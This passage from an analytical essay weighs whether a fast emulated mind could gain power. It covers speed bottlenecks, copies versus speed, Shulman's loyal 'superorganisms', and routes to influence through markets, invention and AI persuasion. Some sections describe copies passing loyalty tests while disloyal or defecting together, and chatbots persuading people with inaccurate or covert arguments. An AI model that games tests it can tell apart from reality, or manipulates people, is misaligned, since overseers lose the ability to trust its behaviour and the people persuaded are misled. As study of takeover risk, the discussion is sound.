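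The formula can understate the value of speed when a job has a deadline. Even a perfect weather forecast is useless if it arrives a day late. Sandberg gives several examples of tasks that become possible once a computer passes some threshold of speed. An airbag's control unit must decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. A copy running at ten times human speed would still be too slow for that job, but at 10,000 times human speed, even 15 milliseconds would give it two and a half minutes to look at the sensor readings and think.

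### Slow hands and slow computers

Machines that move things respond slowly, and many of the larger ones respond more slowly still. A robot gripper that takes half a second to close would seem to take 83 minutes to a copy running at 10,000 times human speed. Smaller and closer machines would shorten the delay, but someone would first have to use the large, slow ones to build them.

Thinking faster also doesn't make information arrive sooner. Sandberg points out that a decision can't sensibly come before the evidence for it, so a faster thinker must either wait or act on less evidence. Similarly, if a program fails about once a month in ordinary use because of something its users do, its author may have to wait a month to see the failure, however quickly they think.

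Speeding up a mind doesn't speed up the other computers it uses. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a processor that takes a billion steps a second appears to take a thousand. Compiling a program, which means translating it into instructions the machine can run, might take 30 seconds, which would feel like about a year to the copy. A display would need to show 60 million pictures a second instead of 60 to look smooth. An engineer running at this speed might find a book easier to write than a program, because a book needs little more than a keyboard.

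This is much less of a problem at lower speeds. At 100 times human speed, the 30-second compilation would take 50 subjective minutes.

Programmers have made rough guesses at how much of their time they spend waiting for computers. A games developer guessed 10 to 30 per cent. Someone who writes scientific simulations first guessed 1 per cent, then 10 per cent after thinking about it. By Amdahl's law, if waiting takes up 10 per cent of the time, faster thinking can speed up the work by at most 10 times, and if it takes up 30 per cent, by at most 3.3 times.

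The simulation writer proposed a way around the limit. A fast programmer could split a large project into a hundred separate pieces, write the code for all of them, and then compile and test them together on many machines. In the best case, this would turn a tenfold gain into a thousandfold one. The programmer would have forgotten the code long before the test results arrived, but would have enough spare time to write thorough notes and relearn it. The plan works only if the pieces are independent. If each piece depends on the test result of the one before, the programmer has to wait a hundred times.

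### "Thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks that most stories about superintelligence leave out the time spent waiting. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that someone recognises the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045. He then asks what happens the next day, and answers "not much". Kelly was responding to a scenario in which an AI works out within hours how to design artificial proteins, emails orders to online laboratories, and two days later receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced ones.

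"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like these. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough facts. Researchers need new experiments, and a cell's metabolism runs at the same speed no matter who studies it. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A computer model of a cell can run faster than the cell, but Kelly adds that researchers must check the model against real cells, which also takes calendar time.

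Kelly is right that the facts have to come from somewhere, but the example of proteins has turned out to support both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins by computation, with no new experiment for each one. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* points out that AlphaFold learned from a specialised collection of data that scientists had built up over decades. Their earlier laboratory work made it possible for thinking to replace a lot of later experiments.

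In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version of the argument on The Technium, Kelly says that the most persistent scientists sometimes succeed where the smartest fail. This seems to support the opposing view, because a copy with a few centuries to spend on a problem can be very persistent.

### How much can a mind learn from three pictures?

Yudkowsky makes the opposite case in a short story, *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, and each change gives astronomers one bit of information. The changes stop after a month and a half, and the roughly four million bits form a picture. Another picture arrives ten years later, and another ten years after that.

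With a decade to study each picture, the world's scientists infer the number of dimensions in the senders' universe and then a good part of its physics. By the fifth picture they can predict roughly what they will see. After many thousands of years they realise the senders are rather slow aliens trying to teach them the word for "rock". They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, read a few of the aliens' physics papers, order proteins from the aliens' laboratories, and persuade an alien to mix vials that come in the mail. The proteins assemble themselves into tiny machines, three days after contact began in the aliens' time.

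Yudkowsky argues that people use far less of their evidence than they could. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but ten well-chosen bits can pick out one from about a thousand, and a picture contains millions. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

Thinking of a theory is easier than finding out whether it is true. For an apple near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by less than one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is less than a nanometre, which is too small for any webcam to show. Einstein used an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and the best-known test of his theory had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919. A faster Einstein might have finished the theory years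 earlier, but he would still have had to wait for an eclipse for that test.

The story also assumes an extreme speed. Its people live through half a billion years in three alien days, so they think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. If a signal between two parts of a brain takes 10 milliseconds, the earlier calculation implies that a copy running at that speed would have to fit within a twentieth of a millimetre. The thinking is also done by a whole civilisation of Einsteins, who have no need to hurry. By comparison, one engineer running at 10,000 times human speed would have about 80 subjective years in three days.

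Yudkowsky's people still need the aliens' published experiments, laboratories and hands, but they avoid the long series of failed attempts in between. This is the most plausible way for a fast copy to beat the Amdahl figures, which are based on the copy running the same tests as a person would. People often run an experiment because it costs less than another month of thinking. For the copy, thinking is quick and experiments are very slow by comparison, so it would reread every old result, simulate what it could, and send the laboratory only the tests it could not avoid. If that cut the pump's 73 days of waiting to 20, the project would be 36 times faster instead of 10.

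### Many experiments at once

A copy that can't avoid an experiment may be able to run it alongside others. Suppose a component fails above some temperature, the engineer has divided the possible range into 1,024 steps, and each test takes a month. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time finds the right step in ten tests, but each test depends on the result of the one before, so this takes ten months. Testing 31 components at once divides the range into 32 parts, so two rounds are enough (32 × 32 = 1,024). That takes two months and 62 tests. The engineer could also test every boundary at once, which takes one month and 1,023 tests.

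So a host with money can buy back much of the lost time, but one month remains however many components it pays for. Many projects also need several rounds, because researchers can't choose the second experiment until the first is over. A treatment that might prevent a disease over ten years takes about ten years to test properly, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

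The copy can also choose to prove theorems, design software, study law or write instead of developing drugs or pumps. A fast mind is best suited to work that consists of thinking, where each step depends on the one before and a larger team would not help much. Such work may or may not bring power, but a large gain in even a few fields could matter more than a tenfold gain in all of them.

Recent AI discoveries show the same unevenness. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most have come in fields where researchers can check an answer fairly quickly, with mathematics as the main example. It describes an attempt to extend this to designing binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Protein engineers have usually needed months to design one per target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that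 Anthropic's models worked in 48-hour sessions and in one set-up could use up to 12,500 hours of H100 time. That is about 260 chips running continuously for 48 hours. The models chose where to attach the binder and used existing programs to design and screen candidates, so even the thinking part of the job involved a lot of ordinary computing.

### A theorem and an enzyme

Two results from September 2026 show how different the two kinds of work can be. Both came from large groups of AI agents rather than emulations, so they are better evidence about bottlenecks than about what one fast mind can do.

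The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. OpenAI's agents proved that such a flow can break down, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

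OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company set groups of agents to work on several problems on 1 September. Nearly 100 of these agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model spent 17 hours turning it into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify.

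The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, in solving the problem. One person talking for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 5,000 years to say as much. If 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote about 40 tokens, or 30 words, a second, roughly 12 times as fast as people talk. That is far below 10,000 times human speed, so most of the gain came from the number of agents.

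The 17 hours matter as much as the 88 for the argument about speed. The agents did not need a laboratory, a delivery or a human referee before they knew that the proof was correct. Nearly all of the project, from the first idea to the final check, was computation that faster computers could have shortened.

Understanding the enzyme is taking much longer than finding it did. Anthropic asked about 950 agents to search a huge database of DNA for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours they found more than 200,000 of them, chose about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to the 20 most interesting, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent noticed repeating DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The repeats resembled those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. An experienced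 scientist can need weeks or months for this kind of analysis, according to an Anthropic statement cited by Scripps News.

Then the work moved to a laboratory, where human scientists do all the experiments. Their first tests showed that the cell copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA. In October, weeks after the announcement, they still didn't know what the system did, and nobody had shown that it could edit genes. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, said that robots were not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

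People were close behind, or possibly ahead, in both cases. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent months on what was meant to be a life-defining proof before he met OpenAI's staff on 6 September. OpenAI says that Buckmaster and a colleague had solved a related problem, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was released. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate in Copenhagen, says that researchers there had already found essentially the same enzyme system in unpublished work.

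Sandberg reports Bostrom's suggestion that the value of a discovery lies in having the answer earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. By that standard, if a copy solves in an afternoon a problem that someone else would have solved next month, its speed has gained a month, however many subjective years it spent on the problem. The gain is far greater if nobody else would have solved the problem for a century.

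Scientists first described the CRISPR repeats in 1987 but did not turn the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012. A fast mind might have saved much of that time, since for years hardly anyone studied the repeats, but it would still have had to grow the bacteria. A common laboratory strain divides about every 20 minutes under good conditions, which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience as four and a half months.

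## One fast mind or many copies

A laboratory that wants more work from its copied engineer can run the copy faster or run more copies. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem benefited mostly from there being many of them. Premise 3 covers speed and copying, but both use the same chips, so the host has to decide how to divide the chips between them.

### Dividing the hardware

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a forecast of an economy run by emulations, assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed. The hardware that runs one engineer at 100 times human speed could then run 100 engineers at human speed for the same price.

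At that price, one fast machine is better than 100 slow ones, at least in principle, because it can do whatever they do by running the copies in turn. Each copy gets 14.4 minutes of the machine's day and experiences 24 subjective hours. But 100 engineers at normal speed can't do 100 days of work in one day if every step depends on the one before.

Hanson expects the price of running a mind to stay proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains why this fails at the slow end. A mind running at half speed needs half the computing power but about as much memory, so once memory is the main expense, slowing down saves very little. With 2026 chips, memory is already the main expense at about human speed, because a host needs about 20,000 chips just to hold the engineer's synapses.

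Delays between chips also cap each copy's speed, so a host in 2026 could run fewer copies to make each one faster only between about one and a few tens of times human speed. Once copies reach the top of that range, spending more would only add copies.

Speed suits work that one mind must do alone. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks, while slower minds each do fewer tasks but do them better. A very fast programmer might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system without having to explain parts of it to a colleague.

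Copies suit work that comes in separate pieces, such as searching a million old laboratory reports for one overlooked result. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an observation by computer scientist John Gustafson that makes Amdahl's law less limiting. People who get more processors usually take on a bigger problem, and the growth is in the divisible part. A thousand engineers might not design one pump much sooner than ten would, but they could design a thousand different pumps.

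### Teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar trade-off by comparing single AI agents with four kinds of team, given the same total computing budget, across 260 set-ups. A team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent on a planning game in which each step constrains the next.

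A single agent can see the whole history of the task. A team has to use part of its budget on messages, and each message is a summary that leaves something out. Mistakes also spread within a team. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their work, compared with about 4-fold when a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that one agent matched or beat several on questions that take a chain of steps to answer, as long as both had the same thinking budget and the single agent could make good use of what it had read. In *PACE* (2026), agents that debated each other led a single agent by about 8 points out of 100 when the budget was so small that it cut off everyone's reasoning. With 10 to 100 times that budget, the single agent led by 2 to 4 points.

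Other tests favour teams slightly. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate raised accuracy by 1.3 per cent, and having agents combine one another's drafts raised it by 2.7 per cent. The baseline, asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer, was already a way of using copies.

Unlike these agents, the engineer's copies would all remember the project up to the moment of copying, so they could hand work to each other with less explanation. Sotala expects similar minds to misunderstand each other less. But similar minds are also worse at catching each other's mistakes. In Anchan and Sen's model of this problem for AI agents (*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, 2026), extra attempts help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

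Suppose the engineer has a blind spot that hides the answer to 5 per cent of problems, and each attempt at any other problem has a 20 per cent chance of failing. One copy then fails on 24 per cent of problems. If three copies try each problem and only one has to succeed, they fail on about 6 per cent. Ten copies fail on about 5 per cent, and so do ten thousand, because they all have the same blind spot, so a laboratory that wants to do better has to scan a different person.

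### Ten thousand person-years

One mind running at 10,000 times human speed does up to 10,000 person-years of work in a calendar year, which is much less than the world's existing researchers do in total.

According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), there were 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023, or about 12 million in all. The number had been growing by 4.4 per cent a year. The figure of about nine million that often appears in such comparisons is out of date, since it comes from a UNESCO count of 8.8 million in 2018, which Science Business reported.

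| Speedup factor of one emulation | Person-years per calendar year | Compared with 12 million researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.00003% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0008% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 8% |

So a mind at 10,000 times human speed adds less than a tenth of one per cent to the world's research effort. Even at a million times human speed, which is near the physical limit for a copied brain, it adds about a twelfth. If the engineer works 12 hours of every subjective day, as Hanson thinks emulations might, it does a little over twice as much as someone who works 2,000 hours a year. That would roughly double the figures in the table, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

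Counting person-years probably understates what the copy could do, though. The world's 12 million researchers work for thousands of employers on unrelated problems, and many are racing each other to the same result. The copy can put all its time into one subject. In a field with 1,000 specialists, the copy's 10,000 person-years a year would be ten times the specialists' combined effort.

The copy's years also come one after another, so each idea can build on the last. But Hanson expects an emulated brain to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, as it adapts to what it has already done. At 10,000 times human speed, three centuries pass in 11 days. About 33 times a year, the host would have to start again from a younger saved copy, which would have to learn from its predecessor's notes. Each copy would still have 300 years of continuous thought, far more than any scientist has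 had.

Finally, the host can choose an exceptional person to copy, whereas most of the 12 million researchers are not exceptional. It can also train one copy for ten years and then duplicate it, producing a hundred experts from one education. Hanson expects the thousand most productive people to supply most of the workers in an economy of emulations, and compares them to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Choosing whom to copy helps most when the host knows in advance what kind of person the problem requires.

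### What a copy would cost

The rough 2026 estimate of 20,000 H100 chips for one emulation also puts the cost at $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year, assuming $2 an hour for each chip. The cost ranges from $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, depending mostly on how many synapses the host can safely delete.

A senior expert costs perhaps $200 an hour. If the engineer's copy runs at three times human speed, each subjective hour costs about $13,000, nearly 70 times as much as hiring the engineer. For $350 million a year, the host could employ about 900 such experts full time.

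Chip supply is a constraint as well as price. The estimate uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. Together, all of these chips could run about 2,000 emulations. At three times human speed, the emulations would do about 6,000 person-years of work a year, less than the work of the single mind in the table that runs at 10,000 times human speed. One per cent of the chips would run about 20 emulations.

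Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, used a middling estimate of what a brain computes and found that all the world's computers could match only about a hundred to a thousand human brains. Grace compared this to the extra staff that a project could hire for a few hundred million dollars a year. But published estimates of a brain's computing power differ by a factor of about a trillion, so the true number could be very different.

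AI models are far cheaper than people or emulations. The 20,000 chips that run one emulated engineer could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once. A 2,000-word memo from such a model costs 3 to 9 cents. If the same memo takes the emulated engineer three subjective hours, it is finished in one real hour and costs $40,000. An emulation therefore has to offer something that the host can't get from an AI model, such as this particular engineer's judgement.

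Cheaper hardware could change the comparison with people. If the price of running an emulation halved every two years, the copy would cost as much per subjective hour as the living engineer after about 12 years. Cheaper hardware wouldn't change the comparison with AI models, because they run on the same chips and would become cheaper too.

Compression might further reduce the hardware needed. Even with all its shortcuts, the estimate is about 600 times higher than Carlsmith's figure for the computing power that would match a brain. If a laboratory could shrink the engineer that far, in memory as well as computation, a copy would need about 33 chips and cost $67 an hour at human speed. The AI chips of 2026 could then run 1.2 million copies, equal to a tenth of the world's researchers. Some compression seems likely, because much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with designing pumps.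 But nobody knows whether a program shrunk 600-fold would still develop over the years as the engineer would.

### Shulman's superorganisms

If copies become cheap, they may be able to work together in ways that people can't. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that the best-organised groups would consist of copies willing to die for the group. He calls such a group a *superorganism*, by analogy with an ant colony.

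People tire, so they do their best work for only part of the day, and they do none while asleep. A host can save the engineer's state regularly and find the state in which the engineer works best. For each short task, the host starts a copy from that state, deletes it when the task is done and gives the hardware to another fresh copy. If the task needs background knowledge, one copy learns it first and the host saves a new state to copy from. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

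The host then trains thousands of copies in different ways, tests them all, keeps the best and deletes the rest. It can select in the same way among software changes that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would damage the copy, but the host needs only a few successes, and each becomes the starting point for the next round.

The same methods can produce loyalty. Every copy of a saved state begins with the same motives, so what the host learns about one applies to all. The host can give copies psychological tests, stage temptations, and watch what happens inside the software. Copies might change their minds as their experiences diverge, so the host deletes each one before that can happen. It can then have any number of workers with the same known motives.

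With enough hardware, such copies could staff an entire government. Shulman imagines billions of them filling an army, a police force and a civil service, with perhaps one copy to watch each ordinary resident. A fresh copy would replace each official after a short time in the job, so officials' beliefs would never drift. Such a government could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Neither would be practical in 2026, because assigning one copy to each of a million residents would take 20 billion H100s, about 500 times the world's stock.

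Shulman also considers a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That threat would deter ordinary people, who would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. It would not deter a superorganism, which deletes and replaces its members every day and could rebuild with what it captured.

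How much this matters depends on how quickly the attacker could recover. An economy that loses 90 per cent of its size needs 3.3 doublings to regain it. Shulman expects emulations to double their economy every few weeks, so the attacker would recover in a few months. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, puts the current doubling time at about 15 years, and at that rate recovery would take 50 years. A retaliatory strike would also destroy the copies along with the chips, power stations and cooling systems they run on. Hanson similarly argues in his book that emulations need not fear death but would fear the destruction of war.

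Shulman sees a more hopeful use for the same methods. Two countries that distrust each other could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's laboratories. The inspectors could report violations only in short public messages, and the countries would then reset them to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't carry secrets home.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, and doubted that shared values are as easy to achieve or as useful as Shulman assumes. Living things and human organisations often share values much more closely on a small scale than on a large one. The parts of one brain are more aligned than the members of a family, and a team is more aligned than a nation. If unity took almost no effort, Hanson would expect to see more of it in large groups.

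Keeping the copies' values the same takes effort, partly because values may be mixed up with everything else a mind has learned, which would make them hard to copy separately. If copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

Deleting copies before they change avoids that problem but also deletes whatever they learned. If the host instead lets copies specialise for years, it may have no way to merge them into one mind with all their knowledge. It would then have to choose between one generalist who is mediocre at each job and many specialists who are no longer the same person. This objection is serious for research, because whoever produces a new proof or invention has changed a good deal since starting the project.

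Hanson also thinks that contracts, property and trade can deliver most of the gains that Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the new copy will get certain resources and will end when it can't support itself. The emulation would have to accept death to some degree, but would need much less than complete devotion to a group. The copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from other people's copies, and once those rights exist, using them within the group takes little extra effort.

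The reply is strongest against the idea that emulations would naturally merge into one power covering the whole world. It is less reassuring about a single host with a few thousand loyal copies, and Hanson accepts that workers trained from the same copy would coordinate somewhat better than strangers. Hanson's 2016 book goes further. In the future it describes, short-lived copies do most of the work, at a half to a third of the usual cost. Copies of one person trust each other more than identical twins do, and strong central rulers are easier to sustain because they can run fast and put their own copies in sensitive posts. Favouritism towards one's own copies is such a problem that organisations need strict rules against it.

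### Would the copies accept deletion?

Shulman's and Hanson's accounts both depend on copies that don't resist being deleted. Shulman's best evidence is that people already disagree about what counts as dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might see being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Hanson similarly expects emulations to think of a short-lived copy as a part of their life they choose not to remember.

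Shulman admits that the survey asked only about a person's successors. A copy that has finished its hour of work has no successor. The engineer who carries on is more like a twin who separated from the copy an hour ago and will never know what happened to it in that time. The reviewer for Reason thought deletion would be a huge source of conflict because each copy is a fully aware person with its own identity.

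A host doesn't need most people to accept deletion, however, because it can choose whom to scan. Shulman's example is a soldier who would die for her country, and who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on with her life. A 2016 post on the economics site Econlib describes a nastier method, in which whoever makes the copies can pick docile people, give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives to see how much they can achieve, and then hold every later copy to that standard. Without laws or moral scruples, the post argues, slavery would be an option and self-interest would favour it.

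Copies that object might have little chance to do anything about it. The Reason review notes that a host could give each copy only enough time and energy for its task. That works for a copy that spends an hour checking a calculation, but one needed for ten subjective years of research has plenty of time to think about its own future and develop wishes the host never tested.

Tests also can't guarantee that copies are loyal. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, and to behave especially well as a result. This makes them more reliable in a real emergency if they can't tell it from a test, but a copy that can tell the difference may pass every test and still be disloyal. Because every copy starts from the same state, they all share any flaw that the tests miss. A thousand copies of one guard, facing the same situation, might therefore all change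 sides at the same time, which a thousand different human guards are unlikely to do.

Sotala warns that copied people might cooperate no better than people do today, in which case making many of them could be a disadvantage. Copying drives wages down, so each copy would be poor, and only a group that pooled its earnings would have much wealth to use. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups struggle to do this even when everyone wants the same thing, because each member gains by leaving the effort to the others. A thousand copies of one engineer would have the same problem if each wanted the best for itself, even though they all remember the same childhood.

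## How an advantage in thinking could become influence over people

The engineer's copy could think for a thousand subjective years without changing anything outside its computer. Premise 4 is that its work would turn into *influence*, the ability to get other people to act as one wishes. Influence differs from intelligence, which is how well a mind thinks, and from output, which is what it produces. The copy might design the best pump in the world, but it would have no influence until a factory manager decided to make that pump.

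Suppose only one fast mind exists and nobody else is about to build a second. It could seek influence by making money, inventing things, persuading people, or taking a position in which others depend on it. Speed would help with all of these, but each also includes steps that happen at the pace of people or machines.

### What speed earns in a market

Financial markets are a good place to measure the value of speed, because traders have paid for it for decades. When the price of a contract on American shares jumps in Chicago, the prices of related investments elsewhere are briefly out of date. The first trader to reach them can buy at the old price and sell at the new one. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*. It takes speed but no special insight, because everyone can see the price change in Chicago.

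In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about Britain's 350 largest listed companies, sent over 43 trading days in 2015. Unlike ordinary market records, these messages included failed attempts to trade, so the economists could see when several traders had tried to trade at the same out-of-date price and some had arrived too late.

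For a typical share in the 100 largest companies, a race took place about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable one second later. All the races together were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

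A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react to a simple signal. At 10,000 times human speed, the copy would take 20 microseconds. That is two to four times the usual winning margin, so it would probably lose to ordinary trading programs, which don't have to think. At a million times human speed it might win, but the prize would be no larger. Winning every race in the world would earn it $5 billion, which would pay for only about 14 emulations for a year at the 2026 estimate of $350 million each.

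The copy could leave the races to a program and work on slower decisions, for example by reading every company's accounts within seconds of publication. Fast trading firms also earn most of their money outside the races. Trading firms other than banks took in $114 billion in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). They made $30.2 billion of this by market-making (standing ready to buy or sell at quoted prices) and the rest by trading and investing their own capital.

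The most successful of these firms, Jane Street, had trading revenue of $39.6 billion that year with 3,500 employees (Sen, 2026). That is about $11 million per employee, and more than the $35.8 billion JPMorgan Chase made from trading. Quick thinking doesn't explain all of this revenue, because Jane Street's stakes in private companies such as Anthropic also rose in value.

Jane Street then lost $15 billion in July 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026), part of the loss came from Asian shares that fell gradually while the firm's usual hedges failed to protect it. Fast reactions help little when a bet goes wrong over several weeks, because the trader has to wait to find out that it was wrong. The firm had still made more than $40 billion in the year to July.

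Firms that profit by trading faster than others have become very rich without gaining control of the markets they trade in. Speed lets a trader profit from the difference between an old price and a new one, but only on the shares still offered at the old price. Thinking faster doesn't make that difference larger, and a trader who tries to buy far more shares pushes up the price.

The exchanges also set the rules, so they can halt trading, and they could replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, in which arriving a few microseconds early gains nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to be able to trade at once, by 17 per cent. Large investors therefore have a good reason to ask the exchanges to end it.

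Even a huge fortune gives its owner influence only over people who will take the money and do what the owner wants in return, and they will do it at their own pace. A rich person can buy a newspaper in a few months, but winning its readers' trust takes longer, and much of a government's power can't legally be bought.

### Designs without factories

An inventor gains influence when other people want the invention enough to pay for it, change their plans for it or accept the inventor's conditions. Thinking faster helps with designing the invention, but someone still has to make it.

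Suppose the copy designs a new pump every working day, and setting up a production line takes a year and costs £10 million. A host with £50 million can set up lines for five of the pumps in the first year, leaving about 250 designs unused. Further designs are worth very little while factories are scarce, so factory owners have more say than the copy over what gets made.

If a pump needs a metal that nobody produces in quantity, someone has to open a mine, which commonly takes more than ten years from the discovery of the ore. Some products, such as drugs, also need approval. In the United States, a company must finish years of trials before it can apply, and the regulator aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Buyers can be just as slow. A water company that expects to keep a pump for 20 years will want to see one running before it buys, however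 good the drawings are.

An inventor's designs can come into wide use without the inventor owning a factory. The British company Arm made no chips for most of its history, yet nearly every smartphone runs on its designs. Arm licensed them to companies that could have the chips made, and courts would enforce the licences. It took Arm decades to reach that position.

Software avoids most of these delays, because a useful program can reach millions of people within a day. If they come to rely on it and find it hard to switch, its owner has influence over them. A copy that wanted power through invention would probably do better writing software than designing pumps, although it would still have to wait for people to install the software.

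### Persuasion at reading speed

Nobody can yet test how persuasive an emulation would be, but AI chatbots can be tested, and they also write far faster than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

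The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
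| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each one. The AI models wrote 294 words and took less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Against debaters who had spent about eight hours practising with the AI and studying their old conversations, the AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to zero.

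This is unusually direct evidence that speed can be persuasive, although the researchers changed the length and pace of the replies together, so they cannot say how much each mattered. The unrestricted AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it gave more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

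A copied debater running at far less than 10,000 times human speed could, in practice, match the AI's pace. Debaters usually take 8.6 minutes to produce 294 words. At 50 times that rate, it would take about ten seconds, and the other person would need more than a minute to read them. Beyond that, extra speed helps mainly with preparation. At 10,000 times human speed, a 14-minute conversation lasts 97 subjective days, which is long enough to research everything the other person says.

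The copy could also use the time to talk to other people. While one person reads for a little over a minute, a copy running at 10,000 times human speed could write replies of the same length to about 1,400 others, though it would need very good notes to keep track of them. If it held that many conversations at once and each lasted 14 minutes, it could talk to 6,000 people an hour, and to an electorate of 50 million in just under a year. Many slower copies could do the same.

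Most of those people would never reply. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent responded, and of those only 10 to 20 per cent kept going for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted a million voters, 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would continue for at least an hour.

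Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of spending on AI-generated advertisements in those elections and did worse than the polls predicted. This is weaker evidence, because many other things move voters and an advertisement can't answer questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with AI models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model.

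In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could influence people without asking for their attention. One group of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

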